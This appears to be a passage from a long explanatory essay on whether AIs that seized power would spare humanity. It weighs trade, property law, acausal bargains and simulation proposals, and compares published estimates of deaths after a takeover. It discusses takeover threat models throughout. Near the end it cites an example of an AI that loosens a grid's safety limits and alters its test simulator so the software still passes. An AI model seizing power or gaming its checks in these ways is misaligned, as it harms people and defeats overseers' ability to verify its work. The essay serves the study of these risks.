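| Hours for 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and 15 hot dogs in 9. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours and swaps 15 of them for 30 of Freedonia's buns. Freedonia saves an hour and Sylvania saves five. A Freedonian could make two and a quarter buns in the time it takes them to make one hot dog, and a Sylvanian could make one and a half. Any exchange rate between those two leaves both countries better off, and Yudkowsky uses two buns per hot dog.

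Ricardo's law compares trading with leaving each other alone, but a much stronger country could also seize the weaker one's resources. Suppose every hour of work occupies a kitchen for an hour, and Freedonia has plenty of cooks but no spare kitchens. Trade saves it one hour of kitchen time. If it seized Sylvania's kitchens, it would gain at least 45 hours, and its cooks would get more out of them than Sylvania's do. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European conquest of the Americas. The labour of the people living there wasn't necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land, so comparative advantage gave them no selfish reason not to take the land.

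Wages can also fall below the cost of living without any robbery, because nobody will pay a worker more than it would cost to get the same work done another way. In Ricardo's arithmetic, Sylvania's workers survive whatever they earn. Growing one person's food takes very roughly 10,000 watts of light. Solar panels with 20% efficiency would turn that light into 2,000 watts of electricity, enough to run a hundred minds as efficient as the human brain. An AI that could build such minds cheaply would grow the food only if it found one person's work more useful than the work of all hundred. Nobody can build such minds yet, so human labour might keep its value for some time after AIs became cleverer than people.

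Yudkowsky compares getting sunlight from a superintelligence through trade to selling Bernard Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault valued the biscuit at more than $77, he wouldn't pay that much if he could buy one for less elsewhere. People would have to offer the AI something it valued more than the Earth's sunlight and couldn't make itself with fewer resources.

Information about people might be useful to an AI. Chakrabarti (2025) updates a 2023 open letter that asks future AIs to spare humanity, in the hope that they will come across it in their training data. Chakrabarti points out that humanity is a real example of an intelligent species that evolved, which could help an AI understand any others it meets. He also suggests that an AI should keep people because it will know much more later and might then find a use for them. These are decent reasons for an AI to keep good records and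 perhaps a few thousand people, but weaker reasons to keep eight billion.

### Horses, cows and ants

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to about 3 million in 1960, because tractors and lorries did the same work for less than the price of the animals' hay. As Yudkowsky says, comparative advantage didn't save the horses, because a horse's work isn't always worth the cost of keeping the horse alive.

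Unlike the horses that cars replaced, people own things. Someone whose work has become worthless can still live on savings or investments, as long as the people around them respect their right to the money.

Cows have done better than horses, at least in numbers. The world has about 1.5 billion cattle, because people want beef and milk and can't yet make them more cheaply without the animal. Soares expects that cultured meat could end this, and that an AI would likewise trade with people only until it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner. Even while people still need them, cattle are not an encouraging example, since farmers kill most beef cattle before they are three, though a cow can live for 20 years.

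In her 2023 essay "We Don't Trade With Ants", Katja Grace, co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, disputed the claim that superintelligences would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. She argued that ants could do plenty of useful jobs, such as cleaning places that people can't reach, and that the main obstacle is that nobody can explain the job to an ant or agree terms with it. People and AIs can already talk to each other, so they don't face this obstacle.

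Grace is right that the comparison with ants proves less than it seems to. But being able to talk would help people only while they had something to sell. If engineers could make an ant-sized robot for a penny, they wouldn't hire ants, even if the ants could talk. Her argument is most reassuring about the period when AIs still need people to build and repair things. After a takeover, an AI would try to end that dependence quickly.

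### Property and law

The economist Robin Hanson, in a blog post excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*, compares living among much more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees don't expect to offer many skills, and they mostly want the locals to obey the law and respect their property. Hanson thinks that if robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on their "retirement income" and watch the robots' strange world in wonder, though they wouldn't be at the centre of it.

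This idea is attractive because AIs would only have to care about keeping their own property safe from one another, not about people. Shelters for everyone would need about a quarter of a trillionth of the Sun's output, so people could own almost nothing by the AIs' standards and still live.

A simple model shows when the idea would work. Suppose n equally rich AIs own everything except a share h, which belongs to people. Each AI then has (1 − h)/n. If they take the people's share and divide it, each has 1/n. But suppose the theft weakens respect for property in general, and so adds q to each AI's chance of later losing everything it has. Its expected wealth after the theft is (1 − q)/n, so the AIs do better by leaving people alone whenever

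q > h.

If people owned a billionth of everything, an added risk of two in a billion would be enough to protect them. On this model, people are safer the less they own, as long as they can still live on it.

However, q could easily be zero. European states in the colonial period had elaborate property law that protected their own citizens reasonably well, yet those states took land from people overseas. AIs could similarly agree never to rob each other, and robbing people wouldn't break that agreement or give any AI reason to fear being next. A weak AI among much stronger ones would find the agreement less reassuring, because it might worry that they would later narrow it to cover only themselves. People's best allies would therefore be AIs weak enough to need a rule that protects everyone and strong enough to help enforce it.

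Chakrabarti adds that respecting property would give an AI's future partners evidence that it could be trusted. The letter also suggests that an AI might fear its own creations, because the speed of light would limit its control over copies it sent to other stars, and these might develop different goals over time. If the AI had spared its own creators, it would have helped establish a norm that protected it from these copies. But an AI that could design its copies might prefer to make them loyal to it, which would protect it whether or not people were alive.

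The law would also have to cover more than ownership. AIs could respect everyone's title to their house and still release enough waste heat to kill the people inside, unless the law counted the heat as an injury. People might lose their property legally, too, by selling it to an AI that was much better at bargaining.

In "AI Rights for Human Safety" (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein discuss an earlier stage, when people and AIs can still do each other serious harm. They argue that the two sides would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace to war. The payoffs below are illustrative, with people's payoff first.

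| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people don't attack, the AI gets a payoff of 4 by attacking and 3 by not attacking. If people do attack, for example by trying to shut it down, it gets 1 by fighting back and 0 otherwise. Both sides therefore attack, whatever the other does.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They think these economic rights would make humans safer by letting humans and AIs make many small trades that a war would end. A right not to be mistreated, like the protections some animals have, would in their view do little for human safety.

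Suppose peaceful trade gives the AI an extra 0.1 in every round, and it values each round 5% less than the one before. All its future trade is worth 0.1/0.05 = 2, which brings the total value of peace to 5, more than the 4 it could get from a surprise attack. Each side would still attack if it expected the other to, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. If the AI's gains from trade fell to 0.04 a round, future trade would be worth only 0.8, and a surprise attack would again be worth more than peace.

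The proposal thus offers the most protection while human work is still valuable and people can still fight, and neither would stay true for long after a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They don't expect an AI to have anything like human honour, and people couldn't punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. Only other AIs could enforce the old contracts, and whether they did would depend on whether they saw the breach as a threat to themselves.

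### Aliens as customers

In the notes published by Redwood Research, Greenblatt considers whether outsiders might pay an AI to keep people alive. He thinks it could be enough for a tiny fraction of them to spend a meaningful part of their resources on this, even if most have better things to buy, because sparing people costs so little.

The easiest outside powers to imagine are aliens that the AI might meet as it spreads through space. David Matolcsi, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), estimates that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, because if such civilisations were more common, one of them would already have taken the Earth. At that distance, the AI and the aliens wouldn't meet for about 50 million years, even if both were expanding at almost the speed of light.

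An AI that wanted something to sell after 50 million years would probably store brain scans. Suppose a scan takes a million gigabytes, or about ten bytes for each connection between brain cells. Researchers have stored data in DNA at about 200 million gigabytes per gram, so scans of all eight billion people would weigh about 40 tonnes. The AI could also sell as many copies as it liked. Soares thinks an indifferent AI might well keep scans to sell, and that kind aliens might buy them and give the people somewhere to live. But the AI would not need to keep anyone's body alive in the meantime, and Greenblatt would generally count people it scanned against their will as dead.

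A reader who commented on Greenblatt's notes thought trade with aliens, or the prospect of it, was the most likely reason for an AI to spare people, but gave it only a 5 to 10% chance. The reader's main doubt was about what the aliens would want. They would have to be kind in a very specific way, so that the loss of humans saddened them and a trillion happy beings elsewhere wouldn't make up for it. They might also want human minds for purposes the humans would hate.

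Reputation might give the AI a reason to keep people alive rather than stored. Chakrabarti suggests that aliens who had picked up the Earth's old radio signals could tell whether the humans they met were survivors or recent copies, and would trust the AI more if they were survivors. This assumes that the aliens disapprove of AIs that replace their makers, but some alien civilisations may themselves consist of such AIs.

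### Paying across worlds

The AI might also trade with people it could never meet. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe keeps splitting into branches that can't communicate. In some branches, people may have built a superintelligence that does what they want. They could use part of their universe for whatever the AIs in other branches want, on condition that those AIs spare the people there.

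Neither side could send the other a message or a payment, so each would have to predict what the other would do and act on the prediction. People call this acausal trade. People with a superintelligence to help them could study the kinds of AI that their own civilisation might have built by mistake, and work out which would keep such a bargain. An AI elsewhere could predict that people were likely to do this.

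Let p be the fraction of these worlds that people control, and suppose an indifferent AI controls the rest. In their worlds, people spend a share s of all resources on the AI's goals. Sparing people costs the AI a share c of the resources in each of its own worlds. If it values resources equally in every world, the bargain pays when

p·s ≥ (1 − p)·c.

If c is one billionth, which is a high estimate, and people offer a thousandth of their universe, then p has to be at least about one in a million. If sparing people delayed the AI by only a month, c would be one in 60 billion, and p could be as low as one in 60 million. If people controlled a tenth of the worlds, they would need to offer only nine billionths of their universe, even with the higher c.

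People who only wanted to fill as much of reality as possible with good things would refuse this bargain, since they would give up at least as many resources as they saved. It would appeal to people who cared more about keeping other humans alive than about a few extra galaxies, as many people seem to.

### Soares's objections

Soares had argued against hopes of this kind in the post "Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things". He wrote it for readers who thought that AIs capable of acausal reasoning would be friendly to one another and to us. Such an AI cooperates only when that gets it more of what it wants. If people carelessly build and release it without being able to predict what it will do, their decision doesn't depend on its later behaviour, so it gains nothing by repaying them.

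Bargaining across branches avoids that problem, because the people giving up resources could check. In comments reproduced by Matolcsi, Soares gave other reasons to doubt it, including that too few branches might succeed. Someone can give humanity a 20% chance without believing that 20% of branches succeed, because nearly all of them might turn out the same way and the person doesn't know which way. If success in a doomed world would have taken 75 coin tosses all landing the right way, then p, the share of branches that succeed, is 2⁻⁷⁵, or about one in 40 billion trillion. People in the surviving branches could then offer their entire universe and still not get the others a single star.

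Matolcsi and another commenter thought 2⁻⁷⁵ was far too low. Tiny chance events decide who gets born, and one able person more or less must slightly change the odds of takeover. The commenter supposed that without Soares the probability of takeover would be higher by just one in 10 billion. Branches that split off a few decades ago should then differ in that probability by at least as much, which is far more than 2⁻⁷⁵.

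This is a good reply to the particular number, but it doesn't make the bargain workable. If p were one in 10 billion, people would have to offer a sixth of their universe to compensate for a month's delay. If c were a billionth, they would have to offer ten universes. The commenter accepted that odds like these would make trade difficult.

Counting branches that split off earlier, say 200 years ago, might make p much larger. Soares objected that the people in those branches would be strangers to us and would have a huge number of other doomed civilisations to rescue. The condition already accounts for that number, because 1 − p measures the doomed worlds, but it doesn't account for strangers caring less about us, which would lower s. So the disagreement is about what fraction of civilisations roughly like ours succeed and how much they would give up to save people they aren't related to,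 and nobody has good evidence about either.

Soares also pointed out that AIs in different branches would want different things, such as paperclips in one and giant gold obelisks in another, and people might struggle to work out what to pay. But if there are K equally common kinds of AI, each kind controls (1 − p)/K of the worlds, and people can spend s/K on each kind's goals. The condition for each is

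p·s/K ≥ (1 − p)·c/K,

and K cancels out. Matolcsi makes essentially this argument in a footnote. People would have to know how common each goal was, which he thinks they could find out by simulating how such AIs come about.

Another worry was that people who had succeeded would have better uses for their resources. Soares guessed that one big universe would be more than twice as much fun as two small ones. Matolcsi found this baffling. He said that Soares and Yudkowsky tell people AI will probably kill their children, and that if a promise of one billionth of the future could greatly reduce that probability, they should say so. He added that a small group of willing people would be enough, as long as the others let them use their own share. Matolcsi seems right on this point, since it would be strange if human values shaped the future and nobody would give up a few planets for billions of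 lives.

Soares also said that AIs in other doomed branches might want things done in our branch, and could bid against the people trying to save us.

Soares's main objection is that people who hope for this are counting on someone else's success. If it worked, strangers who had solved the problem would have saved us, and they could do so only because they hadn't relied on being saved. In the comments, people who credit our willingness to pay are compared to a small child taking credit for a fireman's rescue. Matolcsi replied that if the rescuers were genetic copies of people now alive, their decisions would be closely tied to ours. Even then, the bargain requires that people keep control in some branches, so it gives nobody a reason to be less careful.

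The AI might not reason this way. An AI that considers only the effects its actions cause would see no benefit in a payment that happens in another branch regardless of what it does. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that even if acausal reasoning is ideal in theory, agents who use it won't necessarily gain more resources and win out. The reader who gave trade with aliens a 5 to 10% chance gave trade with successful humans in other branches about a 1% chance.

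### Simulated tests of mercy

Matolcsi's own proposal is meant to work on AIs that would ignore a distant payment. If people succeed in building an AI that serves them, they would use a small part of their resources to simulate many civilisations that are about to build a superintelligence. Some of the simulated AIs would take over, and the simulators would watch what they did next. The earliest version of the idea he knows of is a message Rolf Nelson posted on a mailing list in 2007, and Bostrom briefly discusses a related idea in *Superintelligence*.

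To pass the test, an AI has to prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival, but otherwise not harm people. It then has to change its own code so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to tell whether its world is real. The simulators reward an AI that passes with ten real planets. Matolcsi would give two planets for leaving just some people alive and free, or for keeping everyone as uploads. An AI that fails gets at most a computer to run on.

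An AI that takes over in the real world can't be sure it isn't in a simulation testing whether it spares people. Suppose it gives this probability q, and sparing people would lose it one planet in reality but gain it ten in the simulation. Sparing them is then worthwhile if 10q ≥ 1 − q, so q only has to be at least one in eleven. Matolcsi accepts that the real loss would come from the delay, and could amount to several galaxies. He says the simulators should find out how much an AI expects to lose and offer a considerably larger reward.

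He promises rewards and no punishments, partly because he thinks torturing an AI would be wrong. Soares had also argued that a sophisticated AI would refuse to give in to threats, because giving in would invite more of them. That reason for refusing doesn't apply to an offer of ten planets.

Several commenters said that running huge numbers of simulations adds nothing. If people control a fraction p of worlds and run N simulations in each, rewarding the AI with r planets per simulation, the total reward is proportional to p·N·r. An AI that multiplies probabilities by rewards will value a million simulations that each offer ten planets the same as one that offers ten million. For such an AI, the proposal is equivalent to acausal trade and depends on p in the same way. Matolcsi agreed, but he thinks the first AI to take over might reason less neatly, more like people do. If so, it might spare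 people because it thought it was probably in a simulation, even if it would have ignored a small chance of a very large reward.

Other critics doubted that the simulators would keep the promise, because nothing anyone does today can bind people a million years from now, who will have survived and may see little point in giving planets to paperclip makers. One commenter compared Matolcsi to a child who promises to spend all his adult wealth on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi said that he was asking for about one hundred-millionth of the money, and that most adults would humour a child to that extent. The commenter replied that adults can easily spare such a sum because extra money does little for them, but future people might value every additional galaxy as much as the last. Someone else pointed out that a young AI wouldn't know whether people would keep the promise either, and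 would still want to take the offer if it put the chance at one half.

AIs could run simulations too. One commenter imagined an AI that wins, then simulates many young AIs in situations like the one it was once in, so that any young AI will think a friendly simulator is unlikely. If people have only a small chance of winning, the AIs have far more resources for this across all the worlds. Matolcsi answered that the reward, not the simulation, takes most of the resources, and that people would give up many planets to save one Earth. An AI that valued all planets equally would have no reason to give up as many.

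He lists other ways the plan could fail. The AI might think of so many possible simulators, with such different wishes, that it ignored them all. Its goals might be so horrible that no decent simulator would give it planets to pursue them on. Or it might dismiss the idea, as many shrewd people would. In a comment on the proposal, Soares said it was fair to summarize that AIs will kill everyone, with a caveat about exotic cases in which aliens trade for our brain states.

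The plan would also do little to protect people who were in the AI's way during the takeover. Matolcsi would reduce the reward for each person the AI killed, but the whole reward of ten planets is less than one part in 10²¹ of what an AI could gain by winning in reality. An AI that thought it was equally likely to be in reality or in a simulation would therefore give up the whole reward to improve its chance of winning by one in a billion billion. If killing a billion people made its victory even slightly more likely, a reward of this size would not stop it.

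## Estimates of how many people would survive

Several people have weighed these reasons for sparing or killing humans and estimated how many would die after a takeover. Their estimates range from about half to nearly everyone, partly because they don't all mean the same thing by dying.

### What counts as death

An AI that boils the oceans while people are living on Earth has clearly killed them. Whether they have survived is less clear if the AI first scans their brains and keeps the scans, or rewires everyone to approve of whatever it does.

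In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt counts the rewiring as death. He also counts any change made without someone's informed consent as death if they would consider it as bad as dying, or if it turns them into an extremely different person. The same goes for unwanted uploading. He defines extinction as the takeover leading to the death, in this sense, of every human in the universe within 300 years. He doesn't call it extinction if people make an informed choice to die out or to turn themselves into something inhuman.

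Soares uses a stricter test of survival. In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us*, he says that an AI hasn't spared people if it replaces them with an improved imitation. He also counts it as death if an AI destroys people's bodies and sells their brain scans to aliens. He points out that most people believe in an afterlife but still warn their friends about lethal dangers without mentioning the afterlife.

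Suppose someone thinks a takeover has a 50% chance of leaving people physically alive, a 30% chance of destroying them completely and a 20% chance of leaving only scans, which aliens later revive. Their probability of extinction is 50% if the scans count as dead and 30% if they don't. In a 2023 comment, Greenblatt did not count it as killing if an AI preserved everyone's brains and revived them later. He says that counting unwanted uploads as deaths makes little difference to his own numbers, because keeping people physically alive would take an AI only slightly more resources. The distinction makes more difference to Soares, who expects that most ways of preserving people would involve something most people would call death.

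### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's figures all assume that a takeover has happened. He leaves out cases where AIs buy power from people and mostly keep their side of the deal, and cases where uploaded humans hold a significant share of the power. His figures therefore don't apply to every future in which AIs end up in charge, and the cases he leaves out would probably be gentler than a seizure of power.

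He begins with deaths from the AIs' industry. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, whether from kindness or from trade. He has put the chance of slight kindness at roughly 50% and thinks trade is more likely. If the two are independent, his 85% implies that trade is 70% likely, since 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85.

A small motive might still fail, for example because the AIs are racing each other. He puts the chance of failure at about 20%, which leaves 0.85 × 0.8 = 68%. He also sees a 30% chance of a much larger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AIs' resources, which would usually succeed anyway. He therefore lowers the chance of failure to 15%, which gives 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. He raises this to about 75% because some AIs may not want to expand quickly.

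In the remaining 25% of cases, industry kills a large fraction of people, and in 15% it kills everyone. Greenblatt doesn't explain the 15%, but it equals the chance that the AIs have no motive to spare anyone, in which case he expects industry to kill everyone. Averaged over all cases, industry kills about 30% of people, with 15 percentage points coming from extinction and about 14 from disasters with some survivors.

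AIs might also want to kill people, or do something just as bad to them. People feature so heavily in AI training that an AI could end up with strange preferences about them. Greenblatt expects most AIs would give up such specific preferences on reflection. He estimates an 8% chance that these preferences would cause many deaths, including a 4% chance of human extinction.

Finally, people might die in the takeover itself or in earlier failed attempts. Greenblatt thinks this could kill most people, but it could also kill almost nobody, because an AI might need human allies for a while. If industry doesn't cause extinction, he expects the struggle for power to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone.

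The three chances of extinction add up to 24%. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each one gives a slightly lower total:

1 − 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 22%.

Greenblatt's rough guesses are that there is about a 25% chance of extinction and that about 35% of people die in the other 75% of cases. The expected share of people who die is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

His separate figures give the same result. On average, 70% of people survive the industry and 75% survive the struggle for power. About 93% survive hostile motives, if most people die in the cases that stop short of extinction. The product is 49%, so 51% die. Multiplying them treats the dangers as independent, but an AI that cares nothing for people is probably more likely to kill them both during the takeover and afterwards. The deaths would then overlap, and the share who die would be somewhat lower.

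The table below varies two of the inputs. It assumes that industry kills everyone if the AIs have no motive to spare them, and leaves Greenblatt's other figures unchanged.

| Inputs | Chance of extinction | Expected share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's own | 22% | 51% |
| A motive to spare people is 50% likely, not 85% | 54% | 71% |
| The struggle for power is twice as deadly | 27% | 67% |
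| Both changes | 57% | 81% |

The chance of extinction depends mostly on whether the AIs have any reason to spare people. The expected number of deaths depends heavily on both inputs. The chance that a small motive to spare people fails matters much less, since doubling it would add only about four percentage points to expected deaths.

Greenblatt's estimates have varied considerably. In 2023 he gave a 50% chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone, which makes extinction 33% likely. He later lowered his figure for killing more than 99% of people to about 20%. His 2025 figure for extinction is higher than that, even though killing everyone is a narrower outcome. The change in definition may explain some of the difference, but a gap of five or ten points between two such estimates doesn't mean much.

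### Where the other estimates differ

In the newest detailed estimate, *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin expects about 89% of people to die if AIs take over. The estimates below all assume a takeover, but they don't all measure the same thing.

| | Estimate | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 25% chance of extinction; 50% of people die on average | AIs probably have some reason to spare people |
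| Christiano | About a 50% chance that billions die | Conflict between AIs is the likeliest cause of death |
| Reader of Greenblatt's notes | No figure for deaths | Any motive to spare people is at most 10–15% likely |
| Levin | 89% of people die on average | Outcomes with many deaths and many survivors are rare |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Nearly everyone dies, almost certainly | Slight concern for people gets distorted; stored scans count as dead |

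Christiano's estimate, reprinted in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, concerns the deaths of billions of people, which could leave billions alive. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* quotes other guesses of his: a 22% chance of takeover and an 11% chance that most humans die because of one. Together these again imply about a 50% chance that most humans die if a takeover happens. The 11% covers only the ten years after powerful AI arrives, so counting later deaths would raise it.

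Christiano's total is close to Greenblatt's, but he attributes more of it to conflict than to pure indifference. He can see someone putting the chance that an AI cares slightly about people as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%.

The reader of Greenblatt's notes does put the probability of such a motive about that low, while sharing many of his other intuitions. If a motive to spare people is only 12.5% likely and the rest of Greenblatt's calculation is unchanged, extinction becomes about 89% likely and about 93% of people die on average. This one probability can therefore account for most of the difference between Greenblatt's and MIRI's estimates.

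Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he expects its other preferences to distort that concern. In Greenblatt's terms, the small motive often exists but nearly always fails. Soares is also less worried than Christiano about long fights between AIs, because he expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

Levin expects a takeover to kill either hardly anyone or nearly everyone. He thinks people who saw the oceans about to boil would fight desperately, and that the AI would either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths down until they fail, and then deaths can rise suddenly. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

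The comparison is loose, as Levin admits, because a crash happens to all the passengers at once, while people are spread over a whole planet. The Black Death, for example, killed perhaps a third to a half of Europeans. An AI that already had complete control also wouldn't need to exterminate the survivors to be safe. Even if intermediate outcomes are rare, that alone doesn't make extinction likely. An even chance of everyone dying or nobody dying still gives an expected survival rate of 50%.

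Levin's figure is higher partly because he doubts that a rogue AI would weigh its own interests as carefully as Greenblatt supposes. He says that when current AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a deluded or deliberately malicious character. A superintelligence in that state might kill people even if doing so greatly harmed its own interests. This is a fair objection to relying on very small motives to spare people, although an AI that stayed that irrational might find it harder to take over.

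He also gives probabilities that don't assume a takeover. He puts the chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of people at 63%, and between 1% and 99% at 8%. The remaining 29% covers extinction and futures in which a tiny remnant lives in something like a zoo. These estimates imply that about 33% of people die on average. If nearly all of those deaths follow a takeover, his 89% implies a takeover probability of about 37%, so most of the 63% must be futures in which AIs never take over.

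### Why these aren't estimates of doom

General estimates of doom also depend on how likely a takeover is, and they vary widely. Axios quotes the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy as putting the probability of doom at 99.99%, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun considers it much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

The chance of extinction through takeover is

P(extinction through takeover) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover).

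Two people can both put the chance of extinction from AI takeover at 10% and still disagree about whether an AI would spare people. One might think takeover is 10% likely and always leads to extinction, while the other thinks it is 40% likely and leads to extinction a quarter of the time. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris puts the chance of takeover within ten years at about 35% and mostly agrees with Greenblatt's notes. Together, his estimate and the notes imply roughly a 9% chance of extinction from takeover in that period.

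Christiano's 2023 guesses at the probability of doom range from 11% to 46%, depending on how doom is defined. He gave 11% for most humans dying because of a takeover and 20% for most humans dying from any cause within ten years of powerful AI. He gave 22% for takeover itself, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years.

### Whether the difference matters

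Greenblatt and Levin don't think people should act very differently if a takeover would kill 90% of people rather than 25%, because humanity would lose control of the future either way. Christiano considers billions of deaths unacceptable whether the probability is 10%, 50% or 90%, and he also wants humanity to build a flourishing civilisation, not just survive.

A commenter on Soares's post objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who controls distant galaxies. The commenter argued that if people would probably live, telling them they will almost certainly die could frighten them into supporting a cause that matters more to Soares than to them. The commenter compared this to climate activists claiming that one missed emissions target would soon kill everyone.

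Soares denied that he was misleading anyone. He saw no plausible future in which humanity avoided something he would "count pretty squarely as 'death'". He also suspected that people who say they mainly want pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones would change their minds on reflection.

Whether an AI takeover would kill half of all people or 95% of them matters to people who mainly want to stay alive. Under Christiano's estimate of a 22% chance of takeover, their risk of dying in one is 11% in the first case and about 21% in the second. For someone who cares only about humanity keeping control, the risk of losing it is 22% in both cases.

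Another commenter had the opposite worry, that people told they have a 50% chance of dying might imagine the other 50% as a long and happy life under a kind AI. They might even prefer that gamble to a long pause in AI development, during which they would probably die of old age. Christiano replied that losing control of the future with a 50% chance of death is about 70% as alarming as losing it with a 90% chance. He thought this difference mattered much less than whether people believe a takeover could happen at all. He objected to predictions of certain death because he thought they were wrong, not because they were too alarming.

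The cause of death could also affect what people should do beforehand. Greenblatt notes that some measures might save lives without stopping AIs from eventually taking over, because failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. For example, if a rogue AI released a virus to weaken its opponents, good vaccines and protective equipment could save millions, but they would not help against an AI whose factories were heating the whole planet.

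## Why a future missing part of human values might be worth little

An AI that had taken over would decide whether people lived, and it would also control everything else within reach. Yudkowsky's second claim is that almost none of this would be worth anything unless the AI had inherited human values in detail. He says in *Value is Fragile* that the claim relies on about three quarters of what he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias, and he mostly states the conclusion there without repeating the argument. Two years later he summarised the argument for AI researchers in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011). He was answering people who thought that a simple design would make a superintelligence safe, or that nobody needed to constrain one.

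The argument has four premises.

1. Human values have many parts, which don't reduce to one simple rule.
2. Intelligence doesn't bring these parts with it, so an AI will have them only if something in its making put them there.
3. An AI that optimises strongly for its goals will sacrifice whatever those goals leave out.
4. Some parts of human values are so important that losing one of them would ruin the whole.

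If they are all true, a future shaped by an AI that lacks one of those crucial parts will very probably be worth almost nothing.

### Many goods and no single rule

The philosopher William Frankena listed things that people seem to value for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and novelty. According to *Complexity of value*, nobody could write this list as a page of computer code. People often pursue several of these goods at once, but they don't want friendship only because it leads to knowledge. A word like "friendship" is also hard to define precisely enough to exclude worthless imitations.

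Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, test simpler accounts of value by imagining a genie that permanently enforces one moral theory throughout the universe. A genie that maximizes pleasure fills the universe with copies of the smallest mind that can feel pleasure, each repeating one experience. A genie that minimizes suffering kills everyone painlessly. A genie that aims to satisfy people's desires may rewire them to want only to lie on the ground, because their present desires conflict and take many resources to satisfy.

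Most people dislike all these futures, which is good evidence that they value more than any of the three theories includes. A committed hedonist might still accept the universe of tiny happy minds, so this isn't proof. *Complexity of value* acknowledges that nobody can prove value is complex without first settling what makes anything valuable.

### A future without boredom

Yudkowsky's main example is a mind that has almost all human values but doesn't mind repetition. It finds the best experience it can have and replays it forever, everywhere it can reach.

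An intelligent agent has a reason to try new things, because it would otherwise miss better options. But Yudkowsky thinks most possible optimisers would explore only as much as was efficient, and then repeat the best thing they had found. In an online discussion of *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, the longer version of his 2011 paper, one reader said that efficient optimisers do exhibit boredom while they explore unfamiliar territory. Another asked whether this was like saying that they experience hunger if they have to eat.

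Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose an AI has T periods of time. In each, it can try a new experience, whose value to it is a random number between 0 and 1, or repeat an old one. If it tries n new experiences and then repeats the best of them, its expected total is

n/2 + (T − n) × n/(n + 1).

This is highest when n is about √(2T). With a million periods, the AI tries about 1,400 experiences and spends 99.86% of its time repeating one of them. With a trillion periods, it tries about 1.4 million, which takes about a millionth of its time. The share of time it spends on anything new shrinks as its future gets longer.

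The human dislike of repetition also applies only to certain kinds of repetition. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky notes that people don't get bored with living under the same laws of physics every day, but would get bored with playing one level of Super Mario Brothers for ever, even if the colour of the pixels changed slightly each time. A programmer therefore couldn't reproduce this dislike in an AI by telling it never to do exactly the same thing twice. Random static on a screen would satisfy that rule, and people would still find it boring.

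How bad this future would be depends on who is judging it. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, point out that if only conscious experience matters, a rich and varied civilisation might waste resources that could have supported "happiness machines". Someone who held that view and thought the billionth repetition of an experience was as good as the first might consider Yudkowsky's dull universe nearly ideal. Most people would probably consider it a terrible waste, but it is less obvious that a universe full of wonderful, identical experiences would be worth almost nothing, rather than a tenth of what it might have been.

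### A future without experience

Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real. It feels that it has made a great discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but none of these things has happened.

In the reverse case, an AI has every human value except the value we place on experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

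If it is possible, this example supports his claim better than boredom does. People who disagree about pleasure, knowledge and friendship mostly agree that a universe in which nobody feels anything has little or no value. The mistake might also be easy to make. There is no agreed test for consciousness, so an AI that cared only about what minds achieve could replace conscious ones with machines that did the same work with fewer resources, and it would have no reason to notice that anything was missing.

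### Why strong optimisation makes an omission worse

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In one version, called extremal Goodhart, a proxy (a stand-in for the real target) tracks the target in ordinary cases but not at extremes. For example, weight is a good sign of health among underfed children, and a charity that helps them gain weight will usually make them healthier. But the heaviest possible child would be very ill.

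*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its goal is to have few outages and to pass regular simulated tests of performance and risk. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts part of the grid down when a sensor reading gets too high, so the AI loosens the safety limits. It then changes the simulator so that the software still passes. A weak AI might have reduced outages by fixing ordinary bugs, because it couldn't do anything more drastic.

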